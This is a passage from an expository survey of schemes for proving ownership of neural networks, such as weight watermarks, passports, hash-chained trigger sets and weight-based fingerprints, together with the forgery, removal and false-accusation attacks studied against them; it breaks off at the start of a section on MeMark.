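The thief doesn't need to guess which layers have passports, because those layers are missing their scale and bias factors. An owner could fill the gaps with ordinary factors, but the thief could then turn this working set into a passport. The thief could also treat all 18 layers as passport layers. When Chen and colleagues attacked a network with passports in all 18, it lost less than three points of accuracy.

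Choosing individual weights gives far more secrecy. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 589,824 weights, and there are about 2³²⁰⁰ ways to pick 256 of them. But if claimants can name their positions during the dispute, a forger can produce any signature by pointing to a positive weight for each 1 and a negative weight for each 0.

Yao and colleagues show that a hash alone doesn't prevent this. Their forger uses the 256 × 256 identity matrix as a key and hashes it to get 256 bits. The forger then picks 256 weights whose signs match those bits and calls this selection a secret filter. The watermark is the hash of the key, every bit matches, and the model is unchanged. The positions therefore need to be secret from the thief, but the claimant must not be free to choose them.

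### A hash that selects its own weights

In NeuralMark, the scheme that Yao and colleagues propose, the hash of the key serves both as the watermark and as the filter that selects the weights carrying it. The owner proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random key matrix K and hash it with SHAKE-256, a modern hash function with adjustable output length, to get a 256-bit watermark b. The owner can add a name or other text to the key before hashing.
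2. List the weights of one layer in order and write b underneath, repeating it to the end of the list. Keep only the weights above a 1. Then do the same with the weights that are left, for four rounds in total.
3. Average the remaining weights in groups to get a shorter list w̃. Multiply w̃ by K and read each positive result as 1 and each negative one as 0.
4. Train the network with an extra penalty, as Uchida and colleagues do, until the bits read equal b.

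Their illustration uses 16 weights and four-bit watermarks.

| | Owner's watermark 1010 | Thief's watermark 0110 | Weights in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1 to 16 | 1 to 16 | 16 |
| After round 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14, 15 | 4 |
| After round 2 | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 3, 6, 11, 14 | 0 |

In the second round, the owner writes 1010 1010 under the eight remaining weights and keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh. With a long random watermark, each round keeps about half the weights, so four rounds leave about one in sixteen. If the thief's filter is independent of the owner's, the thief's selection will include about a sixteenth of the owner's weights. Yao and colleagues compared the owner's selection with those of five counterfeit watermarks and found that the overlap fell towards zero as they added rounds.

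The judge repeats the filtering on the suspect's model and checks that b is the hash of K. The match rate must also exceed 88.29%, so at least 227 of the 256 bits have to agree.

A forger can no longer pick convenient weights, because any change to the key changes both the bits to match and the weights to read. But the scheme starts from a "subset of parameters", normally one layer. If claimants could choose this subset weight by weight, a forger could put a weight of the right sign in each position the filter keeps, and the identity-matrix forgery would work again. The judge should therefore accept only whole layers, with the weights in a standard order.

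### NeuralMark under attack

Yao and colleagues tested forgery on ResNet-18. They fitted keys that matched counterfeit watermarks at 100% under Uchida's scheme. They tried only ten random watermarks against NeuralMark, because they considered a search infeasible. The match rates were 48.56% on CIFAR-10 and 49.41% on CIFAR-100, as expected for unrelated strings. Ten failed guesses are very little evidence of security, so the case for NeuralMark depends on the hash function and a calculated bound on the probability of a chance match.

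The overwriting experiments are more informative. The attacker knows which layer holds the watermark, has the original training data and trains for 100 epochs (passes through the data). In the main test, the attacker retrains a CIFAR-100 model for CIFAR-10 while embedding a second watermark. The strength λ is the weight of the attacker's watermark penalty in the training loss. The last three columns show how many of the owner's bits still match under each scheme.

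| Strength λ | Learning rate | Accuracy of NeuralMark model | NeuralMark | Uchida | Greedy Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 93.65% | 100% | 100% | 48.82% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 93.53% | 100% | 94.53% | 54.29% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 93.09% | 100% | 53.90% | 49.60% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 91.76% | 99.60% | 73.04% | 50.00% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 91.58% | 92.18% | 62.10% | 49.60% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 75.2% | 50.78% | 47.26% | 53.12% |

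Raising λ does not damage the owner's watermark in NeuralMark, probably because the attacker's penalty acts mostly on other weights. A higher learning rate changes all the weights more and does more harm. At a learning rate of 0.01, the owner keeps 236 bits, nine more than the judge requires. At 0.1, the watermark is gone, but the model also loses much of its accuracy. Yao and colleagues tested no rates between these two, where a thief would look for one that erases the watermark with an acceptable loss of accuracy.

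More rounds of filtering do not reliably help. At a learning rate of 0.01, Yao and colleagues found that 94.92% of the bits survived with six rounds but only 89.84% with eight. They suggest that too many rounds leave too few weights to average.

The attacker's watermark matched at 100% in every run. Yao and colleagues don't count this as a successful attack unless the owner's watermark disappears, because only the owner can show a version of the model with only one watermark. If the judge doesn't ask both sides for such a version, the result is a deadlock.

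Yao and colleagues also embedded NeuralMark in five transformers, the type of network used in large language models. Every watermark matched at 100%. ViT-B/16, an image classifier, reached 39.22% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the watermark and 39.07% without. Two Swin classifiers did about as well as before or slightly better. The other two models were versions of the language model GPT-2, evaluated with BLEU, which measures how closely generated text matches reference text. With the watermark, the smaller version's score rose from 69.36 to 69.59 and the larger version's fell from 68.7 to 67.73. These experiments cover only embedding and performance, since all the forging and overwriting tests used ResNet-18. The argument against forgery should carry over to transformers, because the hash function doesn't depend on the architecture. Resistance to overwriting depends on how training changes the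 weights, so it would need to be tested separately on transformers.

NeuralMark also adds much less training time than passports do. On ResNet-18, four filtering rounds raised the time per epoch from 23.60 to 25.19 seconds, about 7%, while *CHIP* more than triples training time.

### Passports at the activation level

Steganographic Passport, by Cui and colleagues, starts from a hashed passport, as Trapdoor Normalization does. It hashes the owner's picture with SHA-512 and cuts or repeats the result to fit the number of channels in each passport layer. It hides each customer's identity picture in a separate copy of the owner's passport. These copies look almost identical to the original and can pass the fidelity test, so only the hash prevents a customer from posing as the owner.

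As in Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the network has one branch for customers and another for verification. If x is a channel's normalized data, the two branches compute

customers: max(γx + β, 0)

verification: max(γₚ(γₜx + βₜ) + βₚ, 0).

The function max(…, 0), or ReLU, is the network's activation function. A small network computes the factors γₚ and βₚ from the passport, while γₜ and βₜ are additional trainable factors that only the owner keeps. Cui and colleagues regard γₚ and βₚ as part of the activation function, so they call the method "activation-level obfuscation".

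A "balance loss" ties the branches together during training:

Σ |γ − γₜγₚ| + |β − (βₜγₚ + βₚ)|,

summed over the channels of all passport layers. It is zero when both branches apply the same scale and bias. In practice, the accuracy of the two branches differed by an average of 0.00 percentage points on ResNet-18 and 0.01 on AlexNet, compared with 0.38 and 1.24 for Trapdoor Normalization.

The signs of Avg(W ∗ P_γ) × γₚ encode the signature. The first factor depends on the convolutional weights and the second on the small network, so training has to adjust both to produce the right bits.

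A claimant has to pass three tests:

- **Integrity.** The accuracy of the two branches differs by less than 0.05 percentage points.
- **Fidelity.** The verification branch exceeds a minimum accuracy set for the task.
- **Signature.** All bits match the hash before release, or at least 93% once the model is in use.

### The test with stolen branches

Cui and colleagues tested their scheme against the same version of the added-network attack they ran on Trapdoor Normalization. The attacker had stolen both branches and 10% of the training data, and the networks used batch normalization. A forgery counted as a success only if it passed all three tests with every signature bit correct.

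| Network and data | Accuracy, genuine passport | Accuracy, forged passport | Customers' accuracy after the attack | Match with forged signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.89% | 92.87% | 94.70% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.10% | 50.27% | 75.85% | 99.96% |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-101 | 73.56% | 50.06% | 73.00% | 99.92% |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 53.65% | 38.44% | 52.87% | 100% |
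| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.38% | 16.11% | 84.90% | 99.57% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 67.85% | 1.02% | 67.38% | 96.75% |
| AlexNet, Caltech-101 | 71.98% | 35.86% | 71.26% | 98.96% |
| AlexNet, Caltech-256 | 46.07% | 4.93% | 45.00% | 100% |

With a forged passport, Steganographic Passport's accuracy averaged 57.91% on ResNet-18 and 14.48% on AlexNet, compared with 74.55% and 69.32% with the genuine one. No forgery passed all three tests. Much of the protection seems to come from the hash, since Trapdoor Normalization already limited the same attack to 65.01% and 23.07%. On Caltech-256, the forgeries were more accurate against Steganographic Passport than against Trapdoor Normalization, by about four points on ResNet-18 and five on AlexNet.

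The averages also obscure one forgery that nearly succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the forged passport for ResNet-18 matched every signature bit and lowered accuracy by only two points, which would fall within even Fan and colleagues' 3-point margin. It clearly fails only the integrity test, because the two branches' accuracies differ by 1.83 points. The limit is 0.05 points, which on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images means that the branches' totals of correct answers must differ by fewer than five.

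Such a strict limit can also reject honest owners. Cui and colleagues tried two other activation functions on the same network and data. With the genuine passport, the gap between branches was 0.06 points for a sigmoid and 0.41 for a leaky ReLU, both over the limit. With the leaky ReLU, a forged passport reached 91.93% accuracy and a perfect signature match. Cui and colleagues suggest adjusting the limit to the activation function, but have no explanation for the difference.

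The attacker used per-channel blocks, which are generally the weaker of Chen and colleagues' two versions. Cui and colleagues also tried 100 random pictures as passports. The best accuracy on Caltech-101 with ResNet-18 was 13.17%, below the required 73.56%.

Steganographic Passport keeps its signature well when a thief retrains the model for another task. In Cui and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, an average of 97.03% of the signature bits survived, compared with 78.98% for Trapdoor Normalization. Its lowest result was 93.86%, just above the 93% limit.

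### A forgery that needs no training

The verification formula leaves a simpler forgery open. Multiplied out, it is

(γₚγₜ)x + (γₚβₜ + βₚ),

which is still one scale and one bias per channel, as in an ordinary normalization layer. A thief who can choose γₜ and βₜ can therefore make up for any passport.

Suppose a channel in the customers' version has γ = 0.6 and β = 0.1. The thief picks a new picture as a passport, and its average for this channel, Avg(W ∗ P_γ), is 0.5. The hash of the picture requires a negative sign, so the thief makes the small network output γₚ = −0.4, which gives a product of −0.2. If βₚ is 0.3, the thief sets

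γₜ = 0.6 / −0.4 = −1.5 and βₜ = (0.1 − 0.3) / −0.4 = 0.5.

The verification branch then computes −0.4(−1.5x + 0.5) + 0.3 = 0.6x + 0.1, exactly as the customers' version does.

The thief can repeat this for every channel, layer by layer. The signature then matches the hash, the two branches have identical accuracy, and the convolutional weights don't change, so the thief passes all three tests without needing training data or the owner's branch. Cui and colleagues did not test this forgery, but they require the owner to show before release that the model passes all three tests. A thief cannot do this before the owner does, so the date of that demonstration protects the owner against this attack.

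Steganographic Passport also lacks the unique statistic for each signature that Chen and colleagues had in mind. The passport affects the activations only through an ordinary scale and bias, and it is easy to find substitutes for these.

### Hiding a watermark by rearranging the network

NeuralMark and the passport schemes read bits from particular positions, and a thief can change the positions without changing what the network computes. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units. The first unit computes max(2x, 0), the second computes max(−x, 0), and the output is three times the first plus five times the second. Suppose the signs of the incoming weights hold the owner's watermark. All the versions below give the same output for every x.

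| Change | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Bits read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, −1 | 3, 5 | 10 |
| Swap the units | −1, 2 | 5, 3 | 01 |
| Add a unit with no effect | 4, 2, −1 | 0, 3, 5 | 110 |
| Split the first unit | 2, 2, −1 | 1, 2, 5 | 110 |
| Add two units that cancel out | −3, −3, 2, −1 | 4, −4, 3, 5 | 0010 |

The thief can also rescale a unit, for instance by doubling its incoming weight and halving its outgoing one.

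*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* turns these changes into an automatic attack. The attack scatters the new units among the old ones, gives them weights that look typical of the network, and enlarges the filters to change their shape too. The thief needs no data, training or knowledge of the watermark. The attack reduced the watermark match to chance for nine published schemes, including those of Uchida, Fan and Zhang, without affecting the model's accuracy.

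This is a removal attack, but it also helps a forger, who can use it to make the owner's watermark unreadable before embedding another. NeuralMark is probably vulnerable too, since reordering channels changes which weights the filter keeps and which numbers in the key they are matched with. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues test this.

### Restoring the original arrangement

The 2023 attack paper found that a defender could recover the watermark only with access to the original watermarked model. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a recovery method called CANON and reports a 100% success rate.

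CANON removes the padding in four steps:

1. Run some test inputs through the suspect's network and record when each channel is active and how strongly.
2. Group channels that switch on and off together and whose strengths stay in a constant ratio.
3. Add up the outgoing weights in each group, adjusted for that ratio. If the total is close to zero in every layer that uses the group, delete the group. Otherwise merge it into one channel.
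4. Update all later layers to match, including those that add or join the outputs of several branches.

In the small network above, the two halves of the split unit always rise and fall together. Their outgoing weights add up to 3, so CANON merges them back into the original unit. The canceling pair's outgoing weights add up to zero, so CANON deletes the pair.

But these steps cannot restore the channels' original order or scale, because every order and scale that gives the same output is equally valid. To restore them, Jiang and colleagues use the owner's copy of the model from before the attack. They match each recovered channel to the most similar one in the copy, allowing for changes of order and scale.

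They tested nine watermarks on four convolutional networks, mostly using MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits. The table shows match rates for ResNet-18 after an attack that combines several kinds of padding, with each step adding 20% more channels. In all but the last column, the thief also shuffles and rescales channels. RIGA is a 2021 weight watermark by Wang and Kerschbaum.

| Scheme | After the attack | Recovered with the owner's copy | Recovered without it | Recovered without it, if the thief only pads |
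|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | 45.31% | 100% | 60.16% | 68.59% |
| Greedy Residuals | 57.03% | 100% | 50.00% | 56.88% |
| DeepSigns | 48.44% | 100% | 50.00% | 62.50% |
| Fan and colleagues | 40.62% | 100% | 60.94% | 64.06% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 53.12% | 100% | 60.94% | 59.38% |
| RIGA | 45.31% | 97.66% | 99.22% | 96.88% |

The 100% success rate therefore depends on the owner's copy. Without it, the match rates for most watermarks remain close to chance, although Jiang and colleagues write that CANON needs no original model. RIGA's match rate is high, but they don't report the rate its reader gives on an unmarked network, so the watermark may have survived or the reader may give high match rates even without one. When the thief adds only ineffective or canceling channels and does not shuffle or rescale, CANON recovers several watermarks perfectly without the copy, including Uchida's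 and Fan's.

An honest owner will normally have kept a copy, so needing one is not a serious obstacle. Recovery usually takes about ten seconds and rarely more than a minute. It also left the structure of all 36 unattacked models unchanged, so a judge could run it routinely. With the copy, the recovered weights matched the owner's with no measurable error. That match already shows that one model derives from the other, so the watermark is needed only to show whose model came first.

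However, the judge must not let a claimant propose the order of the channels. A layer with 256 channels has about 2¹⁶⁸⁴ possible orders, and a forger could choose one that lines up the signs with a forged signature. The numbers of ones in two random 256-bit strings differ by only about nine, so reordering one string can typically make about 247 bits match. That is over 96%, which is enough to pass *CHIP*'s signature test. The attack works even if the signature has to be the hash of a passport. The judge should determine the order by comparing the weights with a copy that the claimant registered before the dispute.

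The attacks in Jiang and colleagues' tests all preserve the network's function exactly. A thief could instead retrain the padded network briefly, so that the copies of a split channel drift apart and no longer keep a constant ratio. CANON tolerates some deviation, but the tests do not measure how much. CANON also cannot carry changes across attention or layer normalization, two standard parts of a transformer, and none of the four tested networks is a transformer.

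## Binding trigger inputs to their owner

Passports and weight watermarks can settle a dispute only once the judge has the suspect's weights. Until then, an owner who can only query the suspect's service must rely on trigger inputs, which are the easiest evidence to forge.

### Why matching answers prove little

Fan and colleagues needed about 100 seconds to fit forged trigger images to a frozen model, but a forger can make triggers without any fitting. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 94% accuracy gets 600 of the 10,000 standard test images wrong. The forger picks 100 of those images and presents the model's wrong answers as secret labels. All 100 will match, just as the real owner's would. With a language model, the forger can ask 100 unusual questions and record the replies.

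The labels match because the forger chose them after seeing the answers. Several schemes try to take this choice away from the claimant.

### Triggers from a hash chain

*Secure neural network watermarking protocol against forging attack* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) requires the trigger images to form a one-way chain. The owner picks the first image, and a hash of each image yields the next. The scheme assigns the labels, and the owner trains the network to output them. A forger with an already trained model can adjust only the first image, and any change to it replaces all the later images and their labels.

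This makes the result of each attempt random, but the forger can try many times. If a chain has 100 images with random labels from ten classes, an unrelated model will match about ten of the labels. The chance of matching at least 30 is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, so a forger can expect to find such a chain after roughly 40 million attempts, which is feasible with a small classifier. If the judge requires 50 matches, the forger needs about 10²³ attempts. The lower threshold is plausible, since Liu and colleagues calculate a threshold of 29% for Adi's scheme on CIFAR-10 as a compromise between catching thieves and protecting innocent developers.

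Hashing also has a practical drawback: images made from hashes look like noise, and a network learns them separately from its main task. If a thief trains a new model on the stolen model's answers, the new model may therefore not inherit the watermark.

### Chain and Hash for language models

Russinovich and Salem (2024) apply a similar idea to text in *Hey, That's My Model!*. The owner writes a list of questions and a list of possible answers. For each question, the owner hashes that question together with both lists, and the hash selects the answer the model must learn.

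Suppose there are three questions and eight possible answers, numbered 0 to 7: apple, river, copper, violin, lantern, pepper, glacier and button. The hash is a large number, and its remainder after division by eight determines the answer. The remainders below are invented for illustration.

| Question | Remainder | Required answer | Remainder if "salt" becomes "sugar" | New required answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
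| What color is the seventh door? | 5 | pepper | 1 | river |
| Who guards the salt? | 2 | copper | 6 | glacier |
| Where did the kite land? | 7 | button | 2 | copper |

Every hash covers the whole list of questions, so changing one word in the second question changes all three answers. Without this link, a forger could work on one question at a time. If there were 256 possible answers, they would reword each question about 256 times before its hash selected the model's usual reply, so ten questions would take about 2,560 attempts. Because the questions are linked, all ten hashes must select the model's usual replies at once, which takes about 256¹⁰, or 10²⁴, attempts.

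As with image chains, this protection depends on the threshold. If the judge accepted two correct answers out of ten, a forger would need only about 1,500 attempts. Each attempt takes little computation, since adding a space to a question changes every hash but usually doesn't change the model's replies. The judge must also require all the possible answers to be different, or a forger could list the same word 256 times. If the model can run code, a question could instruct it to calculate the hash and look up the answer itself. The judge can prevent this by turning such tools off.

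Russinovich and Salem also train the model with random padding around the questions and varied system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. This keeps a thief from hiding the answers just by telling the model to reply in a different style.

As with hashed passports, a thief can still write new questions and train the stolen model to answer them as the hashes require.

### Restricting the trigger pattern

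Some owners cannot choose the labels in advance. They publish an encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of features, and customers add classifiers for tasks the owner doesn't know about. *SSL-WM* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains the encoder to give nearly the same features for every input that carries a secret pattern. Any classifier a thief adds will then tend to give these inputs the same label.

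The owner doesn't need to know which label this is. The check measures how evenly the answers spread over the classes, using the Shannon entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in class i. If the answers are spread evenly over ten classes, H is 3.32 bits. If they are all the same, it is zero. The owner compares the entropy for marked inputs with typical values for ordinary ones and claims the model if the gap is more than three times the normal variation. Stolen encoders averaged 33.50 on this scale, and no unmarked model scored above 1.22.

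A claimant who may use any pattern can forge this kind of evidence. Lv and colleagues demonstrated this on an earlier encoder watermark by Wu and colleagues, whose pattern makes classifiers give a wrong answer, with no particular one required. They computed a universal adversarial patch, a small image that causes errors wherever it is pasted, and it passed as the watermark in 92.32% of cases on average. An attacker could also optimize a patch to push every picture towards one class, which is the behavior SSL-WM tests for.

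SSL-WM therefore constrains the trigger pattern, and its resistance to forgery depends on how much freedom the constraint leaves. If a rule fixed only the size and position of a 10 × 10 color patch, a forger could still optimize its 300 color values. If the patch were derived from a hash of the owner's name, the forger could not optimize those values directly but could still try many spellings of the name.

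### A secret outside the model

*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps part of the evidence outside the model. A registration authority draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits, uses it to generate the weights of a small encoder, and selects some ordinary texts. The owner runs the texts through the encoder and trains the language model to recover them from the scrambled output. In a dispute, the judge runs one of the texts through the encoder, sends the output to the suspect's service and checks whether the reply resembles the original text.

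Someone who steals the model does not get the encoder, so they cannot tell which inputs trigger the behavior. A thief can see the judge's query and the reply, but the judge uses a new text for each dispute, and Xiong and colleagues found that training the model to forget one such pair did not stop it from recovering the other texts. The same attack soon broke two older methods that use fixed questions and answers. Deleting words or substituting synonyms does not easily spoil the evidence either, because the model learns the texts in an error-correcting code and an approximate match is enough. But a thief who controls the service could refuse long strings of hexadecimal digits, which few customers would send.

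The method recognized the protected models in all tests on 12 language models, and the owner's evidence survived further training on 52,000 instructions. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, scores fell from 59% to 56% for LLaMA2-7B and from 64% to 55% for Mistral-7B.

To test forgery, Xiong and colleagues tried three kinds of guess on eleven protected models: random hexadecimal strings, texts scrambled with a random key, and texts scrambled with a key that was almost correct. None worked, which shows that the model responds only to the right key. But like the tests with random passports, the experiment doesn't cover a forger who has the weights and searches for inputs that make the model print a chosen text. That forger's main obstacle would be the authority, which picks both the key and the texts.

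A thief can also apply to the authority for their own key. Embedding a new secret in LLaMA2-13B took five minutes on one graphics card, and the model would then probably respond to both keys, though Xiong and colleagues don't test this.

They also argue that nobody can work out the encoder from a few observations, because every part of the scrambled text depends on every part of the original. That is too weak a condition. Their default encoder is linear, which means that it multiplies the input by a fixed table of numbers. If the table is

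| 2 | 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |

then every output depends on every input. Yet the input (1, 0) gives (2, 1) and the input (0, 1) gives (1, 3), so two observations reveal the whole table. A real encoder has a much larger table, and a single dispute would reveal only a little of it. But thieves who pooled queries from many disputes might recover it, if the queries showed the numbers precisely enough. A nonlinear encoder would make this harder.

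### Accusing an innocent model

A false accuser has to register evidence before the target model exists, so Liu and colleagues use adversarial examples that fool almost any model trained for the same task.

The accuser trains a model, F_A, and several others independently of it. They then take ordinary images and adjust them to minimize

L(F_A(x̂), y) + Σ βL(F(x̂), y),

where x̂ is the adjusted image, y is the wrong label that the accuser wants, L measures how far a model is from giving that label, and the sum runs over the other models F. The weight β is one divided by their number. If any wrong label will do, the accuser instead moves the image away from the correct label. At each of 100 steps, the program nudges every pixel in the direction that helps most, while keeping it within 16 brightness levels of its original value. An image that fools ten different models will often fool an eleventh.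 Making 100 such images took between 9 and 19 minutes, apart from the time needed to train the models.

Liu and colleagues attacked six schemes:

- Adi's trigger set.
- EWE, which trains the network to process trigger images much like ordinary ones.
- Blind watermark, which hides a logo in the trigger images.
- DAWN, which gives customers a few deliberately wrong answers, so that a model copied from those answers will repeat them.
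- Lukas's fingerprint, which looks for adversarial examples that work on copies of a model but not on independent ones.
- Dataset inference, which tests whether a model is unusually confident about the owner's training data.

The judge needs a threshold for each scheme, which can be strict or middle. The strict threshold is the lowest score among several stolen copies that the judge makes. The middle threshold is the average of the scores of stolen and independent models. The table gives both thresholds, followed by the score that an innocent model received under attack. In these tests, the accuser and the victim used different architectures and data. The last two columns cover Amazon's Rekognition service, which the accuser could not inspect.

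| Scheme | CIFAR-10 thresholds, middle / strict | Innocent model | Rekognition thresholds, middle / strict | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 29.0% / 48.0% | 94.3% | 42.4% / 59.0% | 68.4% |
| EWE | 32.9% / 64.0% | 69.3% | 2.9% / 2.0% | 68.0% |
| Blind watermark | 61.5% / 100% | 94.3% | 55.5% / 56.0% | 68.4% |
| DAWN | 38.5% / 76.0% | 69.3% | 26.0% / 45.0% | 68.0% |
| Lukas | 57.5% / 87.0% | 94.3% | 28.5% / 36.0% | 68.4% |
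| Dataset inference | 81.4% / 72.8% | 100% | 14.1% / 8.2% | 99.9% |

With the middle threshold, every accusation succeeds. Liu and colleagues write that the strict threshold stops only the attack on the blind watermark, but according to their figures it also stops the attack on DAWN for CIFAR-10. However, a strict threshold can also help a thief escape, because if the judge requires all 100 triggers to work, the thief only has to make one of them fail.

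Dataset inference fails even without an attack, because a judge using it would rule against people who had only trained on similar data. On CIFAR-10, an independent model can score 90.0%, so the middle threshold for that dataset is higher than the strict one.

The accuser doesn't need a very good model either. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75.0% accuracy beat the middle thresholds of all six schemes against a victim model with 86.3% accuracy. Developers who train on rare or private data may be safer, because the accuser needs similar data, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

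### What it would take to stop false claims

Most of these checks count the inputs on which the suspect's model gives a prearranged wrong answer. An accuser who is allowed to choose the inputs can therefore succeed if they can make adversarial examples that work on models they have never seen. Liu and colleagues conclude that preventing all false claims is as hard as preventing adversarial examples from transferring between models, which is an unsolved problem.

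Liu and colleagues' argument applies only when the accuser can adjust the inputs, which a strict hash chain prevents. If an accuser alters one image, the rest of the chain changes too. An innocent model will therefore match only about one label in ten, regardless of who registered first. Liu and colleagues did not test a hash-chained scheme.

They did test DAWN, which uses a hash more loosely. DAWN uses a keyed hash of each image to decide which wrong answer to give, but it first removes small differences between images. Otherwise, customers could spot the false answers by sending the same picture twice with slight changes. Because of this tolerance, more than 88% of the adversarial images still had the same hash input as the originals, so their labels remained valid. The accuser could discard the others.

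Liu and colleagues consider several other remedies:

- The judge can train independent models and reject any trigger set that works on all of them. An accuser might use repeated disputes to learn how those models behave, so the judge would have to limit the number of claims. The test also needs a trustworthy registration date. Without one, the accuser can query the victim's model directly and make triggers that work on it alone.
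- The judge can generate the triggers. For watermarks, every owner would then have to involve the judge before releasing a model, even though few of them will ever have a dispute.
- The accuser can supply a cryptographic proof that they followed the procedure. This doesn't help with Adi's scheme, where the accuser picks the images before the part that the proof covers.
- Developers can train their models on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the innocent model's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the middle threshold for Adi's scheme. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long.

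A hash chain would solve the problem with the cryptographic proof, because anyone could check how the images were made. But it cannot protect a fingerprint, because the owner has to search for inputs that reveal the model's existing traits, and an accuser can do the same.

### Requiring a particular target

*FIT-Print* tries to make this search harder. Many fingerprinting methods only check whether two models react alike to some test inputs. An accuser can make independent models react alike by choosing abnormally easy images, which all good models classify correctly and confidently. With ModelDiff, which measures how differently two models react, such images reduced the distance between independent dog-breed classifiers from 0.131 to 0.093. Stolen copies averaged 0.108, so ModelDiff measured a smaller distance for the independent models than for actual copies.

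With *FIT-Print*, the owner must instead register a specific 256-bit target, such as a small black-and-white logo, along with images that make the model reproduce it. The judge accepts the claim if fewer than 31.6% of the bits (at most 80) are wrong. If each bit were random, the claim would pass with a probability of about one in a billion.

The scheme has two versions. FIT-ModelDiff derives each bit from an original image and an altered copy. The bit is 1 if the model's outputs for the two are similar enough and −1 otherwise. FIT-LIME divides an image into 256 blocks, hides different combinations of them and measures how much each block affects the model's certainty. The sign of each effect gives one bit.

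Both versions recognized all 48 stolen models, including ones the thief had pruned, copied through queries or adapted to another task. Neither raised a false alarm in 144 comparisons with independent models. Five older methods that also need only queries had false alarm rates of 4.0% to 39.6%. The margin is much narrower if the service returns only its top answer, without probabilities. Independent models then got 36.9% of the bits wrong on average with FIT-ModelDiff, compared with the limit of 31.6%.

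The paper tests false claims by letting an accuser also optimize the images on independent models. The error rates of other innocent models hardly changed and stayed above the limit. The paper supports this result with a calculation in which every bit has an even chance of matching, because the accuser knows nothing about the victim's model. But Liu's attack works because an accuser can predict how an unseen model will behave. The paper acknowledges that it has no formal proof of resistance.

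For FIT-ModelDiff, an accuser can predict the bits without any optimization. To get a 1, the accuser submits the same photograph of a rose as both the original and the altered copy, because every model gives identical outputs for identical images. To get a −1, the accuser submits photographs of a rose and a tulip, because any model that can tell them apart gives very different outputs. The accuser can therefore extract any logo from nearly every competent flower classifier, including ones that haven't been trained yet.

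*FIT-Print* penalizes large alterations when an honest owner creates the images, but the judge's check doesn't limit them. A limit would rule out the tulip but not the repeated rose. If half the logo's bits are 1, the accuser matches 128 bits automatically and needs only 48 of the other 128 to pass. To match those 48, the accuser needs small changes that alter the output of unseen models, as Liu's adversarial examples do. Banning identical pairs would not help much, because the accuser could add a little noise that models ignore. FIT-LIME has no such obvious shortcut. On average, innocent models got about 51% of its bits wrong, close to chance, compared with 56% to 58% for FIT-ModelDiff.

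### Fingerprints without inputs

The judge can do without chosen inputs if the suspect hands over the model's weights. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) computes a fingerprint for language models from the weights alone. Zhang, Xu and Zheng expect adversarial examples to remain a risk for *FIT-Print*, because examples aimed at a particular target can also transfer, though less easily.

Their fingerprint comes from attention layers, in which a transformer decides how much each word should influence the others. Two tables of weights, W_Q and W_K, control this decision. A thief can reorder or mix the numbers in both tables without changing what the model does, so comparing the tables directly is unreliable. The fingerprint instead uses two products,

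W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_Qᵀ W_K,

and records the 256 largest singular values of the first and the 256 largest eigenvalues of the second. These numbers describe how strongly a matrix stretches space in different directions. A matrix that stretches one axis threefold and leaves the other alone has the singular values 3 and 1, and swapping the axes doesn't change them. Likewise, the thief's rearrangements leave both sets of values unchanged.

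The judge calculates the values for the first eight layers, rescales them and adds up the differences between two models. A total below 24 counts as evidence that one derives from the other. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developers had trained extensively on code was 20.98 from the original, while the closest unrelated model in the main comparison was 34.53 from its target. A heavily pruned version of Llama2-7B was just below the threshold, at 23.25. The method was right in 99.6% of comparisons on a benchmark of 65 models, but Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold because it gave the best accuracy on that benchmark.

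They also show that when a white-box fingerprint depends on inputs, the choice of inputs can make unrelated models look similar. HuRef, an earlier method, combines the weights with a text that the claimant supplies. They raised the similarity between two unrelated models, Llama2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, from 28% to 95% by repeatedly altering the text and keeping the best versions. With REEF, another earlier method, just switching to a different collection of texts raised the similarity between Llama2-7B and an unrelated model from about 0.2 to 0.68.

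With SELF, an accuser has no text to alter and would have to change a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues tried to make a copy of Llama2-7B look like Qwen2.5-7B. The attempt ruined the model, but its fingerprint remained much closer to Llama's (a distance of 6.1) than to Qwen's (about 52.7).

Some false accusations are still possible. Two large tables of random numbers can differ in every entry and still have almost the same singular values, because these values discard much of the information in a table. Two developers who follow the same published recipe might therefore end up with similar fingerprints, even if they train their models separately. The tests compare models from different families, so they don't cover this case. An accuser who trained and registered a model from a popular recipe could then have a claim against everyone who used it later.

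The method also does not detect thieves who copy a model's outputs instead of its weights. FuseLLM-7B started from the weights of Llama2-7B and learned from the outputs of two other models. Its distance from Llama2-7B was 0.44, but its distances from the other two were 56.5 and 44.6, which would suggest they were unrelated to it. Because the distance between two models is the same in both directions, a close match also does not show which model came first.

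## Registering the evidence before release

A forger has to see a model before fitting evidence to it. An owner can therefore rule out this kind of forgery by proving that their evidence existed before anyone else had the model. Riaño and colleagues require this proof for MeMark, their watermark for spiking networks, after showing how easily a claimant can fit a key to it.

### Fitting a key to MeMark

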